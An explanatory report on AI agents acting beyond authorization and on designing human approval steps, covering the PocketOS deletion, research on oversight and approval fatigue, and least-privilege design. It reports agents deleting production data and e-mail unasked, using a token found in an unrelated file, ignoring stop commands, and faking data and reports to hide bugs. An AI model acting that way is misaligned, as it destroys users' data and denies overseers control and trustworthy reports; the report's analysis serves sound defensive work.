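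A rule that covers only AI-assisted changes also relies on people to say when they used AI, as does Ars Technica's policy for its reporters. An engineer who types in a change after reading an AI tool's advice might not think of it as AI-assisted. Amazon says roughly this happened in March. A reviewer could have caught the mistake only by knowing that the wiki page was out of date, and an expiry date on the page might have worked as well as a review.

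### Nine seconds at PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. It ran the software on Railway, which hosts other companies' programs and data. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane described what happened when he used Cursor, a programming tool whose built-in agent was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

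The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it found that its login details did not match those the system required. It set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which Railway stores a database, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

To do that, the agent needed a Railway token, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses for its services, but Railway accepted it for almost anything, including deleting volumes. The agent sent a single command to Railway's API, the interface programs use to give instructions to a service, and Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The volume held both the production database and its backups. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

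When asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. Like the explanation from Replit's agent, this one was produced on request, though here it fits the sequence of events. The agent also quoted one of its rules, which forbade "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Read literally, the rule covered only commands to Git, a program that tracks versions of code, and not a command to a hosting company, but an engineer would have understood its purpose.

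The agent deleted the database on Friday 24 April 2026, though sources disagree about the date. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* gives 24 April, while OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, gives 27 April, the following Monday, by which time the story had spread. Crane's own post confirms the earlier date. He wrote on a Saturday that the deletion had happened the previous afternoon, and he called 23 April "the day before our incident".

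### What PocketOS got back

At first Crane could find only a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, rental companies had customers at the counter but no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation e-mails. By the time he wrote his post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, the companies could work again using the old backup, though with large gaps in their data. The OECD entry, whose summary is AI-generated, calls this a "30-hour outage", but 30 hours was how long Crane had been waiting to hear whether Railway could recover the rest.

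Railway recovered the data, so the early reports of a permanent loss are out of date. Crane announced the recovery in a post dated 27 April. Tom's Hardware reproduces the post in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* and describes the data as restored "apparently in full". Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, that the customer is back "with all their data". PocketOS and its customers still lost a weekend's normal business and a lot of working time.

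Recovery was possible because Railway keeps two kinds of backup. Customers can set up their own, and Railway's *Backups* lists daily, weekly and monthly schedules, with copies kept for up to 89 days. One command deleted PocketOS's volume and these backups together, so a more frequent schedule would not have helped. Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case a data centre fails. Abdelwahab says the deletion made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen, which may partly explain why Crane believed they were gone.

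### Dividing the blame

Several things had to go wrong for PocketOS to lose its database, even temporarily. The last column of the table shows the effect of correcting each one alone.

| Cause | What went wrong | Would correcting it have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | It guessed what the deletion would affect and did not ask | Yes, on this occasion |
| Token's scope | A token meant for web addresses could delete production data | Yes |
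| Token's storage | PocketOS kept it in a file the agent could read | Yes, unless the agent found another token |
| Railway's API | It deleted the volume at once, with no way for the customer to undo it | Yes, if someone noticed in time |
| Backup design | The customer's backups disappeared with the volume | PocketOS would have lost only the data since the last backup |

Railway's API probably deserves the largest share of the blame. Railway already guarded against accidental deletions on its website, where customers had 48 hours to reverse the deletion of a volume, but deletions through the API were immediate. The same delay in the API would have made all the other mistakes recoverable, including ones nobody had thought of.

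Railway also had a warning on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. In *Postgress volume lost*, a customer called antjanlaban reported deleting the wrong volume with the same API command while trying to fix a conflict between two volumes. The post does not mention an AI agent. A Railway employee answered that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent, and that the 48 hours applied only to deletions made on the website. If Railway's disaster backups covered every customer, as Abdelwahab writes, this customer's data may also have been recoverable.

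Railway and PocketOS share the blame for the token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted and that each had full power over an account. Abdelwahab says that Railway did offer tokens limited to a single project, but he concedes that the page for creating a token did not make this option obvious. Some engineers blamed Crane for giving the agent too much access, and ACS, the professional body for Australia's technology workers, quotes his reply, "Didn't give it access, it found it." This is true but only a partial defence, because storing a token in files that an agent can read has much the same effect as giving the agent the token.

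The agent was less to blame than the headlines suggest, but Crane's experience is a good reason not to rely on an agent's instructions for safety. He had chosen one of the most capable models available and had written explicit rules for it. He also lists earlier failures of Cursor's safeguards, including one in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. A better model might make such failures rarer, but a single failure was enough to harm PocketOS.

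If the agent had asked for approval, its request would probably have repeated its mistake, as Lobstar Wilde's would have. The command identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers, so Crane might well have agreed to delete what the agent called a staging volume. Railway knew that the volume held a production database and could have said so in the request. Crane wants confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as by text message or email.

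Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to API deletions and to the backups themselves. It says it will make the scope of each token clearer. It also recommends its own agent, which, according to Abdelwahab, holds destructive changes for the user to review. One customer, johanstivenrengifo, claims in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent* that they asked the built-in agent to look into a connection error and that it then deleted the disk with the data. Nobody has confirmed this post, but if it is accurate, the review step did not work as described.

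### The case against reviewing AI-written code

Some engineers argued in 2026 that people should not review AI-written code. They would instead rely on automated tests, staged releases and automatic rollback as soon as the error rate rises.

The best argument for releasing AI-written code without human review is that a company can prevent more failures by limiting each release and reversing it quickly. Suppose a company releases 100 AI-written changes a day, two of them faulty, and each fault makes 1,000 requests a minute fail once every user has the new version. If reviewers catch one of the faults and engineers take an hour to find and remove the other, 60,000 requests fail each day. If the company skips review but releases each change to 5 percent of users first and automatically rolls back faulty changes after two minutes, 200 requests fail each day.

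The company could do both, which would cut failures from 200 to 100. But at 15 minutes per change, preventing those 100 failures would take 25 hours of reading every day. Engineers could use that time to write better tests, which would check every later change. This argument grows stronger as AI produces more code. NDTV reported that Amazon engineers were already shipping more code with AI than the usual review process could handle well.

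The incidents provide some evidence for this view. Clauday's *Cursor + Opus 4.6 wiped a production database in 9 seconds*, an unsigned summary, says that Crane reviewed every line of code and kept separate credentials for staging and production. If so, these precautions did not prevent the loss, because the agent deleted the database without changing any code. Lemkin and Crane both recovered their data from stored copies. At Knight Capital, code review would not have revealed the missed server.

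This evidence shows that code review does not stop an agent with excessive credentials. Studies of formal change approval and of reviewers' capacity are more relevant to whether review catches faulty code, which is a separate question.

Critics of the no-review position can reply that its protections work only for failures a machine can detect. A change that charges some customers twice may cause no errors, since every payment succeeds. A test would catch it only if someone had thought to write one. When the same agent writes the code and the tests, it can build the same misunderstanding into both. Its reports may also be unreliable. According to NDTV, Lemkin complained that Replit's agent had covered up bugs with fake data and reports. A company with no human reviewers would have to make sure that its agents could not alter the tests or the results.

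Rollback restores the old program but does not return money to customers or recall an e-mail. At Knight, returning to the old version spread the fault from one server to all eight. Even a well-designed undo can fail. In July 2026 a Railway customer who had accidentally deleted a volume tried to restore it within the new 48-hour window. The forum post *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* says the customer reattached the volume but could not access the data, which was only development data.

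The no-review position is therefore convincing for changes that a company can release to a few users, measure quickly and fully reverse, such as a new layout for a search page. It is much weaker for code that moves money, deletes records or controls access. Many people who run coding agents seem to make a similar distinction, judging by the instructions examined in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*.

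Even engineers who never read the code would have to decide which credentials an agent gets. Someone at PocketOS could have restricted the token to a single project in a few minutes, and that limit would have applied to every command the agent sent afterwards. Such limits are still needed. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. That is far too fast for anyone watching the screen to save most of them.

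A 48-hour delay like Railway's helps only if someone notices the deletion before it becomes final. Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes because his customers' businesses depended on the database. If an agent deleted an archive of old contracts that a company opens once a year, the 48 hours would probably pass before anyone looked.

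## Experiments on when agents ask and how people review

In 2026, researchers tested how often agents act when they should ask, and whether users catch an agent's mistake when it asks first. They mostly used simulated tasks. The database deletions at Replit and PocketOS do not answer either question.

### How often agents overstep their instructions

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 286 tasks in which an agent could finish the work properly but could also do something the user had not authorized. They took 44 from real cases in news reports, forums, research and other public sources, and varied these to make the other 242. In one task, a user asks for the cause of a programming error and lets the agent read a forum but not post there. One agent posted a reply containing sensitive code from the user's account, then reported the correct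 fix.

The researchers left the forbidden action technically possible to see what agents do when they have access but not permission. The agent could contact a simulated user at any time. This user answered questions and refused any forbidden action the agent proposed, but did not volunteer where the limits were.

Zhang and colleagues ran every task with four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3), at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). The agent overstepped its authorization in 19.2 percent of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 to 26.6 percent, depending on the combination of model, effort and harness. Another AI model judged the runs, and a person who checked 100 of them agreed with 97 of its verdicts on overstepping.

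More capable agents were not reliably safer. GLM 5.3 completed about 95 percent of its tasks but had the highest rates of finishing a task while overstepping. Extra reasoning made almost no difference, with rates of 19.3 percent at low effort and 19.1 percent at high effort.

Agents also overstepped without any attacker. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, they overstepped in 23.5 percent of runs under ordinary job pressures, compared with 17.6 percent when someone had planted malicious text for them to read. The PocketOS deletion fits this pattern, since it began with mismatched login details.

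Agents consulted the user before finishing in 31.8 percent of runs. They overstepped in 14.0 percent of those runs and in 21.6 percent of the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area, but asking may not have caused it. Some tasks may make the agent's limits more obvious, which would lead it both to ask and to stay within them. To show causation, researchers would have to make agents ask in a random half of the runs.

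Even if asking caused the whole difference, making every agent ask would cut the overall rate of overstepping only from 19.2 to 14.0 percent, about a quarter. The simulated user refused every forbidden proposal, so the agents that asked and still overstepped must have asked about something else, acted before asking or ignored the answer. Claude Sonnet 5 consulted the user most often, in 45.6 percent of runs, yet it overstepped in 25.1 percent of the paired tasks with ordinary pressure.

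### Models that ask less when they act

A developer might test an agent's caution by describing an action and asking the agent whether to go ahead. Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, found that this test overstates how often models ask for approval when they do the work themselves.

The benchmark has 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Most scenarios come in pairs that differ in one feature. For example, an agent is told to clean up a folder. In one version it proposes moving a file to the trash, where the user can recover it for 30 days, and in the other it proposes deleting the file permanently. Each of the ten models judged every scenario five times.

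Pochampally then gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks, with simulated tools and a way to ask the user. Every model asked less often than it had when judging the scenarios. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5 percent of its judgments but asked the user a question in only 4.2 percent of the tasks. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the share fell from 40.0 to 6.7 percent.

The reason for the drop is unclear because the two tests differed in several ways. In the tasks, the model had to work out the action itself, and the instructions didn't mention permission. Real agents usually work under similar conditions, so the lower figures probably better reflect how they behave.

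Whether a model should have asked is partly a matter of opinion. Three computer science students labelled the scenarios and agreed only moderately with one another. The models acted in 20 to 59 percent of the cases where most of the students would have held back, and held back in 19 to 29 percent of the cases where most would have acted. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the lowest rate of overstepping in Zhang and colleagues' test, acted in 55 percent of the cases where most of the students would not have.

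The matched pairs show what the models responded to:

| Change in the scenario | Fall in how often models acted, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The user had not asked for this action | 78 to 100 |
| A mistake would cost more | 0 to 65 |
| Nobody could undo the action | 17 to 63 |
| Other people would see the result | Almost none |

The last row matters for publishing, where the harm comes from other people seeing the result, as with MJ Rathbun's post about Scott Shambaugh. But the evidence is thin, because Pochampally tested each feature with only 12 pairs built from three kinds of situation, and some pairs changed more than one thing.

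A high score on such a test can also mislead. Pochampally wrote a three-line rule that looked for risky words, and it agreed with the students more often than eight of the ten models did. But its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs, so it missed most of the differences that should have changed it.

Models did much better when they had written rules for exactly when to ask. Three models followed such rules with 97 to 100 percent accuracy, and their only errors were unnecessary questions. That seems hard to reconcile with the case of Replit's agent, which broke an explicit instruction to show every change first. One likely explanation is that the tests were short, while Jason Lemkin worked with his agent for days, and even a very low error rate adds up over thousands of actions.

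### Complaints and incident reports

Most evidence from real use comes from people who report that something went wrong. For *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities about AI. They used a language model to search the posts for failures, defined as cases in which an agent handled a task in a way the user did not expect, and found 6,623 of them in 4,367 posts.

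Agents took a consequential action without asking in 276 of these failures (4.2 percent) and asked needlessly in 81 (1.2 percent). Another 7.5 percent involved work outside the task. The most common complaint, at 15.4 percent, was that the agent kept running without making progress.

The 4.2 percent is a share of complaints, and nobody knows how many tasks the same users gave their agents without posting about them. People are more likely to write about a deleted folder than about an unnecessary question, which would make needless asking look rarer than it is. But silent actions may be undercounted too, because users may never discover them, while they always notice a question. The sample is also heavily skewed towards programmers, and the search missed about a third of the failures when checked against human labels.

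Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users of agents, with 14 to 17 people rating each type of failure. How often a failure appeared on Reddit was almost unrelated to how many of these users had experienced it. The users rated needless asking among the least serious failures, at 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 5. They generally expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice, and they considered acting without asking both serious and hard to notice.

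*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses two public catalogues of AI incidents, which draw largely on news reports. The researchers searched 3,754 records for products they considered agents and kept 695 incidents after removing duplicates and cases that did not fit. In 60 of the 695, someone could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it before it took effect. The agent was highly autonomous in 54 of those 60.

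The difference is striking because only 242 of the 695 incidents involved high autonomy. But journalists choose which failures to report, and they are more likely to cover a database deleted in nine seconds than one an engineer saved. When an approval step works, there is no incident to report, so the catalogues cannot show how often such steps succeed. The catalogues also repeat disputed claims. Wang and colleagues describe the Kiro outage as at least the second of its kind at Amazon Web Services, a claim Amazon denies.

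The incidents are more useful for showing how a check can fail. In one, a director of AI alignment at Meta watched an OpenClaw agent start deleting e-mails from her inbox. Yan (2026) notes in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that she had told it to confirm before acting. The agent ignored the stop commands she sent from her phone, and by the time she reached her computer to end the program, it had permanently deleted more than 200 e-mails.

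### What people approve when an agent asks

Yan tested whether people supervising an agent catch its overreach. In August 2026, 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through one day of e-mail, travel and other errands. The assistant proposed the same 18 actions to everyone. Eleven were necessary for its assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them.

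The participants worked under one of three arrangements. The first group approved or rejected every action. For the second group, a language model had already decided which actions could go ahead and which needed the person's approval. The third group first wrote their own rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. For each, they chose "allow" (a standing permission), "ask" or "never".

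| | Approve every action | Model filters first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

People who were asked to approve each action did best, but they still let through about two in five of the actions they should have stopped. They spent roughly eight seconds on each request. Their lead over the group with its own rules was statistically significant, but the difference between the model filter and the rules was not after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

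In the second group, the filter worked as intended, passing all seven overreaching actions and only three necessary ones to the participants. They still approved 46 percent of the overreaching actions, so escalation protected them only partially.

The group that set its own rules did worst mainly because those rules rarely decided whether an action could go ahead. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule. A "never" rule would have blocked all the unauthorized reading of private data without stopping any necessary action, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it.

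Yan cannot explain why this group approved more. The people with the strictest views had already blocked some actions with "never" rules, so those who still received requests may have been more permissive. That could explain only part of the difference, because the 40 percent in the table includes the actions that "never" rules blocked.

Some approvals were not mistakes from the user's point of view. The next table shows how often people approved each overreaching action when they saw it.

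| Action nobody had asked for | Approve every action | Model filters first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
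| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Most people probably saw the call to the airport as helpful. Excluding it lowers the first group's approval rate for overreaching actions from 40 to 32 percent but doesn't change the order of the three groups. The low approval rates for the public post suggest that people did consider the consequences.

Participants' earlier answers give better evidence of lapses. Before the simulated day began, they answered questions about what an assistant should be allowed to do. In the group with its own rules, 56 requests were for overreaching actions that the person had said the assistant should never take, and participants approved 24 of them. Some may have changed their minds when they saw the details, but in an 11-minute session, some probably approved requests without considering them.

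All three groups reported a high degree of control, including the group that blocked the least. A company that asks users whether they feel in control would therefore learn little about whether its approval step works.

The study put no real money or data at risk, and a person may look harder at a request that affects their own bank account. Yan also recruited some later participants only for the group with its own rules, so the final groups were not fully random. The result was similar among the first 94 people, whom Yan assigned at random, although only 16 of them were in that group.

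The experiment does not isolate automation bias either. Measuring it would require showing people the same request with and without a machine's recommendation, and Yan's requests included no recommendations. People in the second group may have assumed that the filter would have stopped anything bad, but their approval rate was only about six points higher than the first group's.

Wang and colleagues include one case of over-reliance, a fatal Tesla crash. The driver had used the car's Autopilot system regularly for months. On his last trip, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes, and he had his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of them, despite 13 warnings. He was "on the loop", meaning that he was supposed to monitor the system and intervene if needed, rather than approve each action. A single crash cannot show how common such behaviour is.

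### Approval rates in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of permission requests. The company sees this as a sign that manual review can become habitual, but adds that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, warns that frequent requests lead to approval fatigue.

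The 97 percent figure does not prove approval fatigue. If one request in 100 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99 percent and someone who never reads the requests approves 100 percent. The first group in Yan's study approved 94 percent of necessary actions and 40 percent of overreaching ones. If one action in 100 were overreaching, they would approve about 94 percent overall, and nobody could tell from that number how many overreaching actions they had approved. To show how well its users review requests, Anthropic would have to report what share of the harmful ones they refused.

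Anthropic has made "auto mode", in which a model reviews actions in place of the user, the default on several of its plans. It says this mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. That is plausible if users approve almost everything. But Anthropic chose the measures, sells the product, and promotes auto mode as a way for customers to get more work done. Yan cites an independent test in which automated permission systems, given deliberately ambiguous instructions, missed some actions they should have passed to a person.

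Anthropic's earlier study of autonomy found that experienced users used automatic approval more often than newer users, but growing trust may not be the only reason. Anthropic points out that Claude Code at that time asked for approval of every action by default, so some users may have changed the setting to suit the way they had always wanted to work. Users who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to keep using it, and people who had a bad experience may have left long before.

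Interrupting also becomes harder to rely on as the agent works for longer, because few people will watch a screen closely for 45 minutes. According to jc-aiwiki, a site that summarises the study, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds, which is short enough for a user to watch.

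### How the number of requests affects review

If attention runs out, asking about more actions could make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this idea with a simple model. A software filter gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a chosen threshold go ahead, and the filter escalates the rest to a person, whose reliability depends on how many requests they have already seen:

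reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (requests beyond capacity), but never below 0.2

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests. The share they catch falls to 60 percent by the 45th request and is 20 percent from the 65th onwards.

If the threshold for asking approval is low, the reviewer gets too many requests, and if it is high, dangerous actions go through without review. Turan tried different thresholds on 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as installing a package or deleting a folder.

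| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions missed at the best share | Dangerous actions missed if all are escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, escalating everything is worse than escalating about two-thirds of the actions, because the actions with the lowest scores are mostly safe and leaving them out saves attention for the others.

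Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. No human reviewers took part, and the assumed formula doesn't let the reviewer take breaks or recover overnight. Turan labelled the 125 actions alone, and a language model supplied the risk scores.

Language models also played three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, as a test of whether they would agree on which actions were dangerous. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The most relaxed reviewer rated 87 actions as safe, and the most cautious rated only 45 as safe. Human reviewers may agree more or less than these simulated ones did.

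The best shares in the table should not be used as targets, because Turan chose hard cases on purpose. A person should have approved or blocked 83 of the 125 actions (66 percent). In ordinary use, most actions are harmless, so the best share to escalate would probably be much lower.

Yan's experiment showed no sign of fatigue at a small scale, since the people who received the most requests blocked the most overreach. This doesn't contradict Turan's model, because 18 requests is below two of the three capacities in the table. But it suggests fatigue is not the only reason people approve requests they should refuse. The Citigroup trader, who had 711 warnings in one window, was in a very different position from someone answering 18 requests.

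DORA, a research programme on software delivery that is now part of Google, asked teams in its 2019 survey whether significant changes needed approval from a senior manager or an outside board. Teams that needed this approval tended to deliver software more slowly, and DORA found no evidence that their changes failed less often. A survey cannot establish the cause, since a company may add approvals because its changes keep failing. The finding applies to approval by people outside the team, who may know little about the code, rather than review by a colleague. The survey also predates coding agents, which have increased the amount of code that people have to review.

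### Rare and costly errors

The most damaging mistakes are the hardest to study because they are rare. In Yan's simulated day, 7 of the 18 actions were overreach, so participants saw one every few requests and had good reason to stay alert. An engineer who approves an agent's commands might see a disastrous one once in several years, and the experiment doesn't show how that engineer would respond.

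Directly measuring what share of disastrous actions people catch would take a lot of reviewing. If one action in 10,000 is disastrous, researchers would need about a million requests to get around 100 disastrous ones, enough to estimate the share to within about 10 percentage points. At ten seconds each, reviewing those requests would take nearly 2,800 hours for a single version of the approval step.

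Researchers could save time by planting errors among real requests. But if they plant one in every 50, reviewers will learn to expect them and read more carefully than usual. With only one in every 10,000, the experiment will again need a million requests.

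## How to design an approval step

Even with only 18 requests to review, Yan's participants let through about two in five of the actions they should have stopped. An approval step is therefore poor protection on its own, and it is most useful for the few actions where a mistake would be serious. Whoever sets up an agent has to identify those actions before the agent starts work.

### Sorting the actions

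*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes an "Approval Gate" that applies three sets of rules in a fixed order. The first set forbids certain actions, and nothing overrides it. The second lets low-risk actions through without a request for approval. The third sends everything else to a person, including any action the rule writers did not anticipate. The paper presents the gate as one entry in a catalogue of designs and does not measure whether it prevents losses.

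Suppose an online shop wants an agent to answer customers, pay refunds and update prices. The shop should first list what the agent could do with its passwords and tokens, which may be much more than its job requires. PocketOS created its token to manage web addresses, but the token could also delete the database. If the agent has a command line or a web browser, no list will cover everything it can do. The shop could instead give it a few narrow tools, such as one that refunds a single order.

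The next step is to sort the actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do, the two properties Huang and Zhou use.

| | Small possible loss | Large possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | Allow: add a label to a customer's message | Ask, or try it on a few customers first: change the checkout page |
| Hard to undo | Allow up to a daily cap: refund $15 | Ask: refund $900. Forbid: delete the order records |

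The shop can't sort actions by tool name alone, because the $15 refund and the $900 refund use the same tool. Its rules also need the amount, the recipient and the data involved. When the shop is unsure whether it can undo an action, it should assume it can't. Waghmare and Sufi's ratings of agent tools show how often two assessments of the same action differ.

The whole procedure fits in a few lines of pseudocode:

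```
for each action the agent proposes:
    if the action is forbidden:
        block it
    else if it would exceed a cap:
        block it and alert the owner
    else if the rules allow it:
        carry it out and log it
    else:
        save the exact action and show it to the reviewer
        wait for an answer, up to a time limit
        if the reviewer accepts in time and the facts are unchanged:
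            carry out the saved action and log it
        else:
            cancel it, log it and tell the agent why
```

If nobody answers, this version cancels the action. That is the right default for a refund or a deletion, which can wait until morning, but not for cases where delay does harm, such as a server failing at night. For those cases, the owner should choose a safe fallback in advance, such as moving customers to a spare server, and name a second person to call.

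An approval should also expire. A shop owner who accepts a price change at nine in the morning may no longer want it at five if a supplier has since raised its prices. When a request fails, the system should give the agent the reason, so that the agent does not try to take the same action another way.

### When a review pays

Reviewing an action is worthwhile if the loss it prevents, on average, is greater than what it costs:

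probability of error × share of errors caught × loss avoided > reviewing cost + cost of delay

Suppose 2 percent of the shop's refunds are wrong and a reviewer who spends 90 seconds on each refund catches 75 percent of the wrong ones. At $40 an hour, each review costs $1 in labor. The delay costs another 50 cents because some customers write again to ask where their money is. Reviewing a $400 refund therefore saves an average of $6 (0.02 × 0.75 × $400) at a cost of $1.50, while reviewing a $20 refund saves only 30 cents. The savings equal the cost at $100, so the shop should review refunds above that amount and let the agent pay smaller ones.

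Only money the shop can't get back counts as loss avoided. If the shop usually recovers half of a mistaken refund, the threshold rises to $200.

The formula leaves out the cost of wrongly rejecting a good action. Yan's most careful group rejected 6 percent of necessary actions. If the shop's reviewer rejected good actions at the same rate and each wrong rejection cost $10 in complaints and extra work, the average cost of a review would rise by about 59 cents, and the original threshold would rise from $100 to about $140.

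A review can be worthwhile even if the reviewer never sees a mistake. If one database deletion in 100,000 is wrong, each wrong deletion costs $5 million, and the reviewer would catch half of them, each review saves $25 on average. The reviewer's catch rate is the weak point in this calculation because no experiment has measured it for errors this rare.

### One hour for 500 actions

A reviewer's time is usually limited, so the organization must also decide how to divide it. Suppose a reviewer has one hour for the 500 actions an agent proposes in a day. If each action gets equal time, the reviewer can spend about seven seconds on each and might prevent 30 percent of the loss that would otherwise occur.

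Alternatively, software could pick out the 40 riskiest actions, and the reviewer could spend 90 seconds on each. If those 40 account for 95 percent of the possible loss and the reviewer catches 80 percent of it, the review prevents 76 percent of the total (0.95 × 0.80). The same hour of work prevents about two and a half times as much loss.

All these percentages are assumptions, and the result depends heavily on the sorting:

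| Share of the possible loss in the 40 chosen actions | Share of the total loss prevented |
|---|---|
| 95% | 76% |
| 70% | 56% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 37.5% | 30%, the same as seven seconds on every action |
| 8% (40 actions chosen at random, on average) | 6% |

Even quite poor sorting can prevent more loss on average than a quick look at every action. But it can do worse when a single action accounts for most of the loss. Suppose one deletion accounts for 60 percent, and the software leaves it out of the review because the agent described it as routine cleaning. The 40 chosen actions then account for 35 percent of the loss, and the review prevents 28 percent, slightly less than the quick look.

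The quick look may also work better than the example assumes. At a similar pace, Yan's participants blocked 60 percent of the overreaching actions, though they had far fewer requests to read. If a seven-second look caught 60 percent of the loss, the selective review would be better only if the chosen 40 accounted for at least 75 percent of the loss.

The reviewer can check the sorting by reading some of the actions that the software left out. Reviewing the 33 riskiest actions each day instead of 40 leaves time for seven of these, chosen at random, or 140 in a month of 20 working days. The reviewer would have about a 94 percent chance of finding at least one mistake in that month if the software had mis-sorted 2 percent of the actions it left out, but only a 13 percent chance if it had mis-sorted one in 1,000. Rare actions that could do the most harm therefore need a fixed rule that doesn't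 depend on a risk score, such as "always ask before deleting a database".

### The agent that lost its instruction to wait

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta whose OpenClaw agent deleted her e-mail, had tried to create an approval step with a written instruction. In February 2026 she asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted from her posts in Willison, 2026).

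Yue said the arrangement had worked on a small test inbox, where Fortune (2026) reports she had used it for weeks. Her real inbox was so large that OpenClaw had to summarise the conversation, which was also the step that failed for Lobstar Wilde. She believes the summary left out her instruction.

That is Yue's own diagnosis, and it may be incomplete. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, another user suggested that the agent had other instructions to be proactive, and Yue replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find but might have missed one. The size of the loss is also uncertain. Fortune says the entire inbox was deleted and Yan says more than 200 emails were, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that the agent attempted to delete emails.

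Whichever the cause, the agent could delete e-mail the whole time and, as at Replit, only an instruction in its conversation restrained it. A model may lose such an instruction, misread it or give it less weight than another. Testing could not reveal the problem because the test inbox was too small to require a summary.

An approval step is more reliable when a separate program enforces it. The agent would get a credential that can read e-mail but not delete it. To delete something, it would have to send a proposal to the separate program, which holds the credential for deleting and uses it only after Yue presses a button. If the agent lost the instruction to get permission and tried to delete e-mail directly, the command would fail.

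Such an arrangement has to meet a few conditions:

- The agent can't read the stronger credential or change the program's rules.
- The agent has no other route to the same result, such as a browser that is already logged in to the mailbox.
- The approval comes from the person through a channel the agent can't use, so the agent can't answer its own request.
- The program carries out the action that the person saw, even if the agent has since changed its plan.

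A language model can still help sort actions, provided that it can only add restrictions. It might send a person an action that the rules would have allowed, but it should not be able to allow one that the rules forbid. Then, if someone manipulates the model, at worst it will fail to flag an action that the rules allow.

Withholding the stronger credential is an example of least privilege, the practice of giving a program only the access its task requires. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a report by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, lists least privilege first among its ten principles for managing agents. The report says existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, but companies need stronger incentives to adopt them. Yue, one of the report's more than 100 contributors, called her own error a "rookie mistake", which suggests that expertise does not replace a technical limit.

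### What a request has to show

Every approval request should show the exact action, its target, its size and how to undo it, because a reviewer can only judge what is on the screen. The table shows two invented versions of a request that PocketOS's agent might have sent. The details in the second are also invented.

| | Request in the agent's words | Request with facts from the hosting company |
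|---|---|---|
| Action | Clean up a volume | Permanently delete a volume and its backups |
| Target | Staging | Production database for customers' bookings |
| Size | Not stated | 80 gigabytes, last changed 20 seconds ago |
| Undo | Not stated | Impossible after deletion |

Crane would almost certainly have rejected the second version, because a database that changed 20 seconds ago is obviously in use.

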